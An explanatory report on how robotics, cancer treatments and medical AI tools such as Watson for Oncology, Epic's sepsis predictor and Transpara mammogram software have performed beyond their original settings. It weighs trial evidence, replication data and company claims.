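Vulcan's slow introduction contrasts with what happened to Blue Jay, which Amazon announced in October 2025. Blue Jay's several arms hung from the ceiling, and it combined three robotic stations into one that could pick, stow and gather items. Amazon was testing it at a South Carolina site, where it could handle about 75% of the types of item the company stores, according to *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon’s latest robotics and AI technology* (Greenawalt, 2025). The company expected it to become a core technology for same-day delivery.

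Amazon shelved Blue Jay in January 2026, according to a Business Insider report cited in TechRepublic's *Amazon Shelves Blue Jay Warehouse Robot Months After Its Debut* (2026). On 25 February the company added a note to its announcement saying that it no longer used the robot.

People familiar with the project told Business Insider that Blue Jay was expensive, complicated to manufacture and hard to put into use. Amazon had designed it for a type of same-day warehouse in which the automation is built into a single large structure, and its fit with that building seems to have been part of the trouble. Fox News' *Amazon shelves Blue Jay warehouse robot* suggests that a ceiling-mounted machine was difficult to install there and almost impossible to rearrange afterwards. Amazon is now moving to a modular type of warehouse called Orbital, which should be easier to set up, and is developing a floor-standing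 robot for it. Amazon doesn't expect to open the first Orbital site until 2027.

None of these reports says that Blue Jay was bad at grasping. The reasons people gave Business Insider have more to do with money and installation, although Futurism's *Amazon's Shiny New Warehouse Robot Just Failed in Spectacular Style* presents the case as evidence that AI struggles with the messiness of the real world. Amazon told reporters that Blue Jay was a prototype and that the company would reuse nearly all of the technology. The October announcement said that the machine was still in testing but didn't call it a prototype.

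Poor performance could still have contributed. The announcement included no success rate or hourly speed, and a high price is easier to justify for a very fast machine.

Blue Jay also shows the limits of faster development. Greenawalt credits simulation and AI with taking it from concept to production in just over a year, compared with three or more for Sparrow. Simulation let the engineers try dozens of prototypes at low cost, but the resulting machine evidently wasn't cheap to build and install.

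### Robot foundation models

Vulcan is a modular system, with hand-designed movements and separate software for vision and planning. Several companies hope to replace much of this with a robot foundation model, which takes camera images and an instruction such as "put the toothpaste in the box" and directly outputs the arm's movements. Developers usually start with a model trained on text and pictures from the internet, then train it further on recordings of robots at work, often with a person controlling them remotely. They hope the model's general knowledge will carry over, so that the robot can handle a brand of toothpaste that isn't in the recordings.

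Google produced some of the best early evidence that robots can handle unfamiliar objects and settings. In 2023 it reported that its RT-2 model succeeded in 62% of tests involving objects, backgrounds or surroundings that were new to the robot, compared with 32% for its predecessor, RT-1. That was a large gain, but RT-2 still failed more than a third of the tests. Gemini Robotics, which Google introduced in March 2025, can control two-armed robots in more delicate tasks such as folding paper.

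Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco company founded in 2024, has concentrated on making such models more reliable. In November 2025 it described a method that trains a model on the robot's attempts and on corrections from people who step in when the robot makes a mistake. Ross and Bagnell used much the same remedy for compounding error in driving. The company said that on some of the hardest tasks, the method more than doubled the robot's output and roughly halved its failures. One robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption.

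These demonstrations are impressive, but they come from the company's own tests, and a robot that runs for 13 hours without stopping can still make mistakes. The contents of a warehouse shelf also change with every pick, whereas an espresso machine stays in the same place. The results are about a year old, and newer models may well do better.

Covariant, founded in 2017 by the Berkeley researcher Pieter Abbeel and three colleagues, started with paid work. By early 2020 its software was running a picking arm for Obeta, a German electrical wholesaler. The companies involved said it could handle about 10,000 different products with more than 99% accuracy. This was an easier task than Vulcan's, because the products came from one supplier's range and the arm picked them from open bins. But the arm was collecting data on real products all day.

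Covariant used data from its customers' warehouses to train RFM-1, a foundation model announced in March 2024. RFM-1 can generate a short video of what is likely to happen after a particular grasp, so the robot can compare grasps before it moves. In August 2024 Amazon hired Abbeel, two of the other founders and about a quarter of the staff, and licensed Covariant's models.

Hudson and colleagues expect learned models to take over more of their robot's decisions too. Their engineered system succeeds often enough to be useful, and every stow supplies training data that pictures on the internet can't, such as how hard the robot pushed and how far things moved. But the robot mostly attempts the stows that its rules favour, so its data contain few examples of other choices. The engineers therefore made it try a riskier or random choice up to 5% of the time.

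### Humanoids in warehouses

Humanoid robots extend the idea of generality from software to the body. A machine with arms, legs and roughly human proportions could in principle work in a building designed for people, so the owner wouldn't have to rebuild it as Amazon does for its mobile robots. The stow robot's engineers took the opposite approach. People hold back the bands with one hand to make room and put the item in with the other, but the engineers built a separate tool for each job. This let several steps happen at once and protected the items from one another.

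Agility Robotics' humanoid, Digit, has done paid work since June 2024 at a warehouse in Georgia that the logistics company GXO runs. It carries plastic boxes called totes from mobile robots to a conveyor. In November 2025 Agility announced that Digit had moved more than 100,000 totes, or about 200 a day. Vulcan stows more than 200 items an hour. Digit's job is also closer to carrying than to picking, since totes have standard shapes that make them easy to grip. Amazon began testing Digit in 2023 for a similar job, moving empty totes.

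Figure, a Californian company, has shown a humanoid robot handling more varied objects. In June 2025 it published an hour of video in which the robot took parcels and soft mailing bags from a pile and turned them so that a scanner could read the labels. The robot took about four seconds per package, fast enough to compete with a person, and turned the label the right way about 95% of the time. At that speed, it would turn about 45 packages an hour the wrong way. Figure ran the demonstration itself, and an hour is too short to show how the robot would cope with a full shift.

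BGR's *Amazon Quietly Abandoned Its Robot Innovation* argues that the high costs and integration problems that hurt Blue Jay are especially common among humanoids. Its main example, the public mishaps of Tesla's Optimus, is weak evidence about warehouse costs. A simpler reason to doubt that humanoids will soon replace specialized arms at Amazon is that its warehouses have flat floors and bring the shelves to the worker, so a picking robot there has little use for legs.

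## Cancer biology: treatments and findings that did not generalise

Cancer is more than a hundred different diseases, and a drug that controls one of them may do nothing for another. Similarly, an effect that one laboratory reports often shrinks or disappears when another repeats the experiment. Both problems slow the search for treatments, whether people or software do it.

### Imatinib for chronic myeloid leukaemia

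Imatinib, a pill that US regulators approved in 2001, is probably the best example of a cancer drug working as intended. It treats chronic myeloid leukaemia (CML), a cancer of the blood. CML starts when two chromosomes in a bone-marrow cell break and swap pieces, joining two genes. The joined gene makes an enzyme that is permanently switched on and makes the cell keep dividing. Imatinib switches the enzyme off by blocking the pocket where it takes in its fuel. Nearly all CML patients have the same faulty enzyme, so one drug suits almost all of them.

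Before imatinib, median survival was three to five years, according to *Four Decades of Molecular Innovation in Chronic Myeloid Leukemia*. The main trial, IRIS, began in June 2000. It randomly assigned 1,106 newly diagnosed patients to imatinib or to interferon with low-dose chemotherapy, the best drug treatment then available. *From fatal disease to functional cure* reports that after a median of 19 months, doctors could find no cells with the swapped chromosome in 73.8% of the imatinib group and 8.5% of the interferon group. After ten years, 83.3% of the patients assigned to imatinib were alive.

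The trial can't show exactly how much of that survival is due to imatinib, because most of the interferon group switched to imatinib after a median of nine months. The alternative is to compare the trial's patients with patients from earlier decades, who differed in other ways. But the gap in survival is much too large for better general care to explain.

Even imatinib doesn't work for everyone. *Imatinib in Chronic Myeloid Leukemia* reports that 45% of the patients had stopped taking it at eight years, including 16% whose results were unsatisfactory. One cause of failure is a mutation called T315I, which changes the shape of the enzyme's pocket so that imatinib no longer fits. Later drugs can block the mutated enzyme too. Imatinib also does much worse when doctors start it late. *Recommendations of the Canadian Consensus Group* describes its results in advanced CML as "usually short-lived",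 probably because the cells have by then acquired other mutations that help them grow without the enzyme.

### Why most solid tumours are harder to treat

Most tumours of the lung, bowel or pancreas resemble advanced CML more than early CML. They usually have several driver mutations, the genetic changes that make cancer cells multiply, so a drug that blocks one may not stop the others. Many drivers are also hard to target with drugs. Imatinib blocks an overactive enzyme, but TP53, the most commonly altered gene in cancer, normally stops damaged cells from dividing, and tumours grow because they have lost this protection. Chemists find it much harder to restore a missing protein than to block an overactive one.

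In The ASCO Post's *Has the Promise of Precision Medicine Been Oversold?* (2018), the oncologist Vinay Prasad warned against assuming that a drug that helps patients with a certain mutation in one cancer will help patients with the same mutation in another. For example, drugs that block the BRAF protein shrink many melanomas with a mutation in the BRAF gene, but on their own they do little for bowel cancers with the same mutation, because those cells quickly reactivate the growth signal by another route.

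The cells within one tumour also differ. Each time a cell divides it makes a few copying errors, so distant parts of a large tumour can have different mutations. A biopsy samples only a small part of the tumour, and a drug chosen to match that sample may fail against much of the rest.

Even a very small number of resistant cells can undo a treatment. Suppose that a tumour about a centimetre across contains a billion cells, and that one cell in 100 million happens to have a mutation that protects it from a drug. Ten cells are then resistant before treatment begins. The drug kills all the others, the tumour disappears from scans, and the patient feels well. But the ten survivors double every month. To reach a billion again, they need

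log₂(1,000,000,000 / 10) ≈ 26.6 doublings,

which takes a little over two years. The tumour is then as large as before, and the drug no longer works on any of it. If only one cell had been resistant at the start, the relapse would have come just 3.3 months later. Real tumours are less tidy, since drugs rarely kill every vulnerable cell and resistant cells may grow more slowly.

Adding a second drug helps for the same reason that adding lidar to cameras helps a car, which is that the two are unlikely to fail together. Suppose one cell in 100 million resists each drug, and the two kinds of resistance are unrelated. Then one cell in 10 million billion resists both, and a tumour of a billion cells will almost certainly contain none. But one mutation can sometimes make a cell resistant to both drugs, and patients often can't tolerate full doses of two at once. Richard Schilsky, then chief medical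 officer of the American Society of Clinical Oncology, told The ASCO Post that tumours eventually become resistant to essentially all targeted drugs.

### How many patients the newer drugs help

Two groups of drugs have raised the most hope since imatinib. Genome-targeted drugs act against a genetic change that a test has found in the patient's tumour. Immune checkpoint inhibitors block signals that tumours use to hold back immune cells, so they don't have to be matched to a driver mutation.

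Prasad and his colleagues produced the most widely cited estimates of how many Americans with advanced cancer these drugs help. *Updated estimates of eligibility for and response to genome-targeted oncology drugs* (Haslam, Kim and Prasad, 2021) covers genome-targeted drugs, and *How many people in the US are eligible* (Haslam, Olivier and Prasad, 2025) covers checkpoint inhibitors.

| Drugs | Year | Eligible, % of patients with advanced cancer | Responding, % of the same patients |
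|---|---|---|---|
| Genome-targeted | 2006 | 5.1 | 2.7 |
| Genome-targeted | 2020 | 13.6 | 7.0 |
| Checkpoint inhibitors | 2011 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| Checkpoint inhibitors | 2023 | 56.6 | 20.1 |

Nobody counts eligible patients nationally, so the researchers estimate the number from cancer deaths. Suppose a cancer kills 60,000 Americans a year, 10% of its tumours have the target mutation, and half of the patients who take the drug respond. Then 6,000 patients are eligible and 3,000 respond, which is 0.5% of the 600,000 annual deaths from all cancers. The researchers repeat the calculation for every approved use and add up the results.

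Checkpoint inhibitors produce a response in 20.1% of all people with advanced cancer, including those who are ineligible for the drugs, and in about 36% of eligible patients. People often misread the first figure as the share of treated patients who respond, as Healio's *Only 1 in 5 people treated with immune checkpoint inhibitors respond* (2025) does.

A response is also much less than a cure. For a solid tumour, it usually means the tumour has shrunk by at least 30%. Haslam et al. (2022) give a median duration of 17.6 months for responses to genome-targeted drugs, and think the true figure is probably lower. They also cite a finding that later studies showed only one in seven cancer drugs to lengthen life, among those that regulators approved based on tumour shrinkage or a similar indirect measure. Some of the others may lengthen life too, since nobody has run the necessary trial for every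 drug.

The estimates are generous in most respects. They assume that every patient gets the right genetic test and the best approved drug, and they use response rates from clinical trials, whose patients tend to be younger and have fewer other illnesses. But they leave out off-label use, in which doctors prescribe a drug for a purpose regulators haven't approved.

Critics say the estimates are too low. A letter to a medical journal, *Moving precision oncology forward* (2018), objected that an earlier edition relied on outdated response rates. That edition used a rate of 16% for the breast-cancer drug trastuzumab, from a trial of the drug alone in which 23% of the patients had tumours unlikely to respond. When the drug is given with chemotherapy, 42% to 72% of patients respond. But some of those patients would have responded to chemotherapy alone, and the 2021 estimate subtracts that share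 for drugs given in combination. It also uses the best available rate for each mutation, which answers much of the objection.

Schilsky made a criticism that is harder to answer, which is that the estimates cover only people with far-advanced cancer and so leave out many whom targeted drugs help earlier. Counting deaths also gives little weight to the most successful drugs. Few people with CML now die of it, so imatinib adds very little to the 7%. The figure is a fair estimate of how often a genome-targeted drug shrinks an advanced cancer, but it is a poor measure of these drugs' overall benefit.

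Between the 2018 and 2020 estimates, approvals of genome-targeted drugs rose by 84%, but the share of patients who respond rose by only 28%. For checkpoint inhibitors, eligibility and response have barely changed since 2020. Alyson Haslam, the lead researcher, told Healio that many new approvals are for close copies of existing drugs and others are for rare tumours.

Genetic tests also find more targets than doctors have established treatments for. Among 600 patients in *Real-world clinical utility of tumor whole-genome sequencing in solid cancers*, 73% had a genetic feature that could in principle guide treatment. Only 27% had one linked to a treatment the health system would pay for, and many of the rest could at most try an experimental drug.

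By comparison, older chemotherapy is general because it attacks dividing cells whatever their mutations, which is also why it harms healthy tissue. *Estimation of US patients with cancer who may respond to cytotoxic chemotherapy* found that 78.7% of Americans with metastatic cancer were eligible for this type of chemotherapy in 2018.

The share of cancer patients who receive checkpoint inhibitors can be much lower than the share who are eligible. *Immune checkpoint inhibitor treatment* reports that 8,641 patients in Sweden received one between 2015 and 2023, or 6.7% of those who had drug treatment for cancer. The Swedish figure includes people with early cancers and covers years before many of the approvals, so it isn't directly comparable with the American estimate. Use also varied widely between cancers, from 73% of treated melanoma patients to 1% of treated breast cancer patients.

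### Findings that other laboratories could not repeat

Researchers choose a new drug's target largely from experiments on cells and mice. If those experiments are misleading, the drug can fail in patients even if the chemists or software designed the molecule perfectly.

By the early 2010s there were signs that many such experiments were unreliable. Researchers at the drug companies Bayer and Amgen reported that they couldn't repeat many published findings (Rodgers and Collings, *What have we learned?*, 2021). Amgen's team confirmed the findings of only six of 53 prominent cancer papers. But neither company named the papers at the time, so outsiders couldn't check the results.

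*Making sense of replications* (Nosek and Errington, 2017) describes replication as independently repeating a study's method and getting the same results, then explains why both parts are hard to define. No two laboratories have identical mice, cells and technicians, so someone has to decide which differences matter. A robust laboratory finding holds up despite differences that shouldn't matter, such as a new batch of antibody or another supplier's mice. It may still not generalise, since a drug that reliably shrinks one type of tumour in mice can fail on other types or in people.

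The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology publicly tested the robustness of findings from prominent papers published between 2010 and 2012. Its organizers sent each replication plan for peer review before starting work, so they couldn't change the analysis to suit the results. They planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 papers but completed only 50 from 23 papers.

Much of the difficulty in repeating cancer experiments came before laboratory work began. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) reports that the data needed to calculate the size of an effect were public for just four of the 193 experiments the team planned to repeat. For 68%, the team couldn't get the data even by asking. No paper described its methods fully enough for the team to design a repeat without further help, and for about a third of the experiments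 the original researchers gave no useful help or didn't reply. Once laboratory work began, two-thirds of the plans needed changes, and the team could make only 41% of those changes.

These obstacles don't show that the original findings were wrong. The project published plans to replicate experiments from 29 papers. It finished the work for 18 and completed some of the experiments for five more, according to *Experiments from unfinished Registered Reports in the Reproducibility Project*. Work on the other six produced no results or incomplete ones.

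The completed experiments tested 158 effects. For most of them, the original paper had reported that a treatment or a gene made a difference. Errington, Mathur and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*, found that the median size of these positive effects was 85% smaller in the replications than in the originals. As a rough illustration, a drug that had given mice 40 extra days of life would give them six. In 92% of comparisons, the effect was smaller in the replication than in the original.

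The project also applied five pass-or-fail tests, such as whether the new result was statistically significant in the same direction. Of the positive effects, 39 of 97 passed at least three tests, compared with 12 of 15 findings of no effect.

Honest research can produce exaggerated effects. Suppose 20 laboratories each test a weak drug on a few mice. By chance, a few will find a large effect, and those results are the most likely to appear in a leading journal. A laboratory that repeats a published experiment is unlikely to have the same luck, so it will usually find something closer to the true effect.

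Some original authors objected to the verdicts on their work. Erkki Ruoslahti, whose team had reported that a small protein fragment helped cancer drugs penetrate tumours, said that several other laboratories had already reproduced the effect. He feared that one failed repeat would make it harder to raise money for a clinical trial. Other scientists argued that the replicating laboratories lacked experience with delicate methods, and that fixing the plan in advance kept them from adjusting an experiment that wasn't working. In a repeat of a melanoma study, for example, tumours in the comparison mice grew so fast that researchers had little chance to see whether the mutation under test sped up tumour growth.

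The project's difficulties give these objections some support, since the team often couldn't make changes it considered necessary. A single failed repeat is therefore weak evidence against a paper. But mistakes by the replicating laboratories probably don't explain all the failures, because the findings of no effect held up so well. That argument is limited, because a badly run experiment can also find no effect. The sample is small and consists of prominent papers, so the 85% figure shouldn't be applied to all cancer research.

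Stricter laboratory standards would have a drawback too. Kane and Kimmelman (2021), in *Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?*, compare laboratory research to a diagnostic test that picks out treatments worth trying in people. The project's results suggest that this test passes too many bad candidates, but Kane and Kimmelman point out that nobody knows how often it rejects good ones. Requiring several successful repeats of an experiment before every trial would spare some patients useless drugs, but it might also delay or discard drugs that work.

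### The long fall in cancer death rates

Despite all this, the US cancer death rate has fallen for more than three decades. By 2023 it was 34% below its 1991 peak, according to the American Cancer Society's *People are now living longer after a cancer diagnosis*. The rate fell by about 1.3% a year on average, resulting in some 4.8 million fewer deaths than if it had stayed at its peak. *Cancer statistics, 2026* (2026) still projects 626,140 deaths for the year, more than in 2003, when the National Cancer Institute set its goal of ending cancer deaths by 2015. The number of deaths has risen while the rate has fallen because the population has grown and aged.

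Much of the improvement came from preventing cancer or finding it early. In *Estimation of cancer deaths averted from prevention, screening, and treatment efforts*, Goddard, Feuer and colleagues (2024) modelled deaths from five common cancers: breast, cervical, colorectal, lung and prostate. They estimated that advances in prevention, screening and treatment averted about 5.9 million of these deaths in the United States between 1975 and 2020. Prevention and screening accounted for 80% of the deaths averted.

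Lung cancer accounts for most of that total, about 3.45 million averted deaths, according to Science News' *Cancer screening and quitting smoking have saved nearly 6 million lives*. In the model, 98% of those came from reduced smoking. For the other four cancers together, treatment accounts for a little under half of the averted deaths. The five cancers do not include CML or melanoma, two of the diseases for which new drugs have helped most.

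Treatment for advanced cancer has improved considerably since the mid-1990s. Five-year survival after a diagnosis of cancer that has spread to distant parts of the body has doubled from 17% to 35%, according to the American Cancer Society's *Cancer statistics report 2026* (2026). For lung cancer at that stage, it has risen from 2% to 10%. Better scans probably explain some of the gain, because they detect small distant tumours that doctors once missed and so add patients with milder disease to the group, a bias that doesn't affect death rates.

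The lung cancer death rate among American men fell by 2.33% a year from 1999 to 2011 and by 4.37% a year from 2012 to 2024, according to *Trends in Mortality Associated With Ischemic Heart Disease and Screenable Cancers*. The rate would halve in about 29 years at the earlier pace and in less than 16 at the later one. Targeted drugs and checkpoint inhibitors for lung cancer came into wide use during the second period and probably contributed, as did the decades-long decline in smoking, but death rates alone don't show how much each contributed.

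## Software for cancer doctors: Watson for Oncology and mammogram reading

Most cancer drugs help only some patients, so doctors often struggle to choose a treatment. IBM built Watson for Oncology to recommend treatments for individual patients. Other companies sell software that reads mammograms (breast X-rays) and estimates how likely each one is to show cancer. This is a much narrower task than recommending treatments, but there is far better evidence that mammogram software works.

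### How IBM built Watson for Oncology

IBM's Watson became famous in 2011 by winning the television quiz "Jeopardy!". IBM then promoted it as a revolution in cancer care, and a company sales representative said it could find "even new approaches" to treatment. Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, a reprint of a 2017 investigation, describes a much more modest product.

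A doctor or nurse entered the patient's details into Watson for Oncology, which sorted possible treatments into green (recommended), orange (for consideration) and red (not recommended). The ranking came entirely from a couple of dozen doctors at one hospital, Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York, who taught the system which treatments they preferred for which patients. The system didn't learn from whether those patients survived. The software listed relevant research papers alongside the treatments, and some users mistakenly thought the advice came from medical literature and practice around the world.

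For some patients, even these doctors had little evidence to go on. At one training session, they had to colour-code treatments for bladder cancer that had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. The surgeon said that removing the bladder seldom cured such patients, and the radiation specialist pointed out that they didn't have a trial to support every decision. Andrew Seidman, one of the hospital's lead trainers, argued that vast experience is the next best thing to randomised trials. His argument is reasonable, but experienced doctors elsewhere sometimes prefer different treatments.

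The system was also slow to update. IBM and the hospital took nearly six years to cover seven types of cancer. During that time, one conference presentation changed the treatment guidelines for metastatic lung cancer within a week, and the trainers had to add new papers and cases by hand.

Some of Watson for Oncology's training cases were invented. STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018) describes IBM slides that attributed bad recommendations largely to training with a small number of "synthetic" patients. Memorial Sloan Kettering replied that it believed the unsafe recommendations came from system testing and that no actual patient had received them, according to Advisory Board (2018). It also said it had originally used real patients' data. IBM called the report inaccurate and out of date, and said that Watson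 for Oncology now covered 13 cancers and that 230 hospitals used IBM's cancer and genomics products (Fortune, 2018).

A small set of invented cases written by a few specialists will mostly contain the patients those specialists think of, and is likely to miss much of the long tail of rare cases. Inventing cases is not necessarily a mistake, since engineers also invent traffic situations to test driverless cars.

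### The MD Anderson project

IBM and MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston announced a separate project, the Oncology Expert Advisor, in October 2013. It was meant to use the records of lung cancer and leukaemia patients to advise on care and match patients with clinical trials, according to ITPro's *University of Texas pulls plug on IBM Big Data project* (2017). Becker's Hospital Review reports that MD Anderson put the project on hold in late 2016 and looked for contractors to replace IBM.

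An audit found that MD Anderson had spent $62.1 million on its IBM Watson project and skirted the University of Texas System's purchasing rules, according to The Cancer Letter's *Lynda Chin’s abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn’t follow standard procedures* (2017). The audit was about purchasing, so it isn't evidence that the software gave bad advice.

Lynda Chin, who led the project, told Scientific American that medical records were full of abbreviations, shorthand and mistakes, and that her team spent many hours trying to get Watson to extract the facts from them. The larger obstacle was a shortage of patients to learn from. Chin said that even 10,000 people with lung cancer was not a very big number. If those patients are divided by ten mutations, four stages and five histories of earlier treatment, the average group of similar patients has only 50 people.

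### Agreement with doctors

Most of the published evidence for Watson for Oncology measured how often it agreed with doctors. Researchers usually gave it the details of past patients and checked whether the treatment their doctors had chosen was green or orange. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* collects results from three countries:

| Country | Breast cancer | Lung cancer | Bowel cancer |
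|---|---|---|---|
| India | 93% | 96% | 81% (colon), 93% (rectal) |
| Thailand | 76% | 91% | 89% |
| China | 79% | 97% | 89% (stage II colon only) |

Oncologists at some hospitals agreed with Watson much less often. At a Danish hospital, they agreed in only about 33% of cases, so the hospital decided not to buy the system. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* (Wu, Aseem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 26 studies of Watson and found agreement as low as 23.2%, for breast cancer in South Korea.

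Results varied even for one disease in one country. *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and Multidisciplinary Teams in Colorectal Cancer* found that Watson's treatment recommendations matched those of Chinese doctors for 66.9% of 175 bowel-cancer patients. *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy* found a match for 91% of 250 patients at a Shanghai hospital.

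The agreement rate also depends heavily on how agreement is defined. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) combined several studies and found 81.5% agreement when either green or orange treatments counted. The rate was 52.7%, in a slightly larger set of patients, when only green treatments counted.

Many disagreements between Watson and doctors had little to do with medical skill. In South Korea, the treatment that Watson most often recommended for breast cancer wasn't covered by national insurance. Danish doctors thought that the system relied too heavily on American studies. Other recommendations were harder to defend. Taewoo Kang, a South Korean surgeon, said that Watson sometimes recommended a taxane, a type of chemotherapy drug, for patients whose cancer had not reached the lymph nodes. In support, it cited a study of patients whose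 cancer had already spread there.

Hospitals could adapt Watson to local practice, but doing so removed much of the reason to buy it. Doctors at Bumrungrad hospital in Bangkok saw little point in teaching the system their own treatments and then having it recommend those same treatments.

### Why agreement isn't benefit

A high agreement rate doesn't show that patients do better. Suppose Watson recommends the doctors' choice of treatment for 90 of 100 patients. Those 90 get the same treatment with or without the software, so it can help or harm only the other ten. For those ten, the agreement rate doesn't show which treatment was better, Watson's or the doctors'. Comparing survival between the 90 and the ten wouldn't settle it either, because agreement tends to be lower for older and sicker patients, who would probably die sooner anyway. The best test would be to randomly assign some patients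 to doctors who use the software and others to doctors who don't.

IBM hadn't run a randomised trial of Watson for Oncology by 2017. Andrew Norden, a former deputy health chief at the company, argued that it didn't need one, since nobody has run a randomised trial of parachutes. But the benefit of a parachute is obvious without a trial, because almost everyone who jumps without one dies. Cancer patients already have an oncologist, so any benefit from adding Watson would be harder to detect.

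Norden's argument is stronger where there is no oncologist. One hospital in Mongolia's capital had none, and its general doctors followed Watson's suggestions nearly 100% of the time. Advice from New York specialists may well have been better than what those patients would otherwise have got. However, these doctors were also the least able to recognise a bad recommendation.

Simpler software sometimes did better than Watson on the measure used to judge Watson. Wu and colleagues describe OncoDoc2, a French system that takes doctors through published breast-cancer guidelines as a series of questions. After a hospital introduced it, the share of decisions that followed the guidelines rose from 79.2% to 93.4%. The increase suggests that the software changed what doctors did, but it isn't evidence that patients lived longer.

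Watson offered little for its price to a hospital that already had oncologists. IBM charged $200 to $1,000 per patient, and linking the system to medical records cost extra. At Jupiter Medical Center in Florida, which hadn't automated data entry, a nurse spent about 90 minutes a week on it. When reporters visited, Watson recommended a chemotherapy regimen the doctors had already identified. IBM eventually withdrew the product, and in January 2022 it agreed to sell much of its Watson Health business to the investment firm Francisco Partners.

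### Epic's sepsis tool: good results that didn't travel

Developers usually test medical software by holding back some of their patient records from training and checking its predictions on them. This test, called internal validation, can be misleading because the held-back records usually come from the same hospitals as the training records, with the same machines and habits. External validation means testing the finished software at a hospital that had no part in building it.

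A tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows why this second test matters. Epic, a large American supplier of medical-records software, built the tool to warn doctors early. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published an external validation at their hospital. They measured the area under the curve, which is the chance that the tool gives a higher risk score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect tool 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 from its own tests, but the tool scored 0.63 in Michigan, a result *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) also cites. The tool missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and still produced alerts for 18% of all patients.

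An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute attributes the failure to information that leaked into the training data. The tool considered whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Doctors prescribe these when they suspect sepsis, so in old records a prescription strongly predicts sepsis. But a warning is most useful before the doctor suspects anything, when there is no prescription yet. The Michigan hospital's patients and record-keeping may also have differed from those in Epic's data.

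### Sweden's mammogram trial

Mammogram-reading software has been tested much more rigorously. In European screening programmes, two radiologists (doctors who specialise in medical images) usually read each mammogram. In the Swedish trial MASAI, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to reading with software called Transpara. The women had their mammograms at four sites in south-west Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022.

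*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes software that gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, set so that about a tenth of examinations fell into each group. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the software could also mark suspicious areas. Radiologists were told to look at the images first without the marks, to reduce the software's influence on their judgment. They were also told to call back every woman in the riskiest 1%, unless the software had made an obvious mistake. The 342 examinations that the software failed to process got ordinary double reading.

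| Result | With software | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women called back for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings with the software. Most of that reduction came from the trial's design, because giving only one examination in ten a second reading cuts the total by about 45%. Even with fewer readings, they found 29% more cancers, with only seven more false alarms. The trial counted readings, not hours, so the time saved could be more or less than 44%.

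The final results concern interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram and before the next screening, or within two years. They tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening. In January 2026, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* that there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it.

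This difference amounts to 11 women, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so the researchers did not show that the software lowers the rate. They had set out to show that it wouldn't raise the rate by more than 20%, and it narrowly passed that test. Some accounts overstate the difference. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), based on material from The Lancet, presents it as a 12% reduction.

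Radiologists using the software found 76 more cancers at screening, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Even at the favourable end of the confidence interval, there would have been only about 33 fewer. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have come to light within two years if screening had missed them. Some would have appeared at the next screening or later, and finding those early is the purpose of screening. Others might never have caused harm, in which case the women were overdiagnosed and had treatment they didn't need. The totals don't show how many cancers fall into each group.

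The types of cancer are fairly reassuring. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, meaning they had begun to grow into surrounding tissue. The other 23 were still confined to where they started, but about half of those were of the most abnormal grade, and cancers of the least abnormal grade did not increase. The next screening round will be a better test, because if the software mostly found dangerous cancers early, radiologists should then find fewer new ones in the group screened with it.

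### What MASAI leaves open

The trial used one make of mammography machine and one version of one company's software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of a commercial model. The newer one gave the top risk score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, against 87.1% for the older one. An update could also make a product worse, so hospitals need to keep checking its performance.

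Transpara probably has a better chance of working elsewhere than Watson did. Its developers used more than 200,000 examinations from multiple institutions in over ten countries, according to ecancer, whereas Watson's recommendations came from one hospital. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* also cites two studies from outside Sweden in which cancer detection rose by 17% and 18% with AI, though neither assigned women at random.

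The saving in work is harder to achieve in the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so there is no second reading to remove. American hospitals could still use the software to find more cancers, but they would save 44% of readings only if they let it clear some scans without a radiologist, which MASAI didn't test.

The Swedish readers were also experienced. All but two of the sixteen radiologists had read screening mammograms for more than five years. Less experienced readers might gain more from the software or trust it too much. Sánchez cites experiments in which readers became much less accurate when the software made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. Doctors may also lose skill. In one study of colonoscopy, doctors working without AI found growths called adenomas in 28.4% of patients before their clinics adopted it and in 22.4% afterwards. Something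 else may have changed between the two periods, but the risk matters for any system that relies on a person to catch its mistakes.

None of the MASAI analyses measured deaths from breast cancer, and Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) quotes a Barcelona radiologist noting that cost-effectiveness is also untested. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that many Swedish regions have started using the method anyway. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, said this mostly means adding the software to existing computer systems. It is therefore much easier to use than Watson, because nobody has to type in a patient's history.

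### Why hospitals still need radiologists

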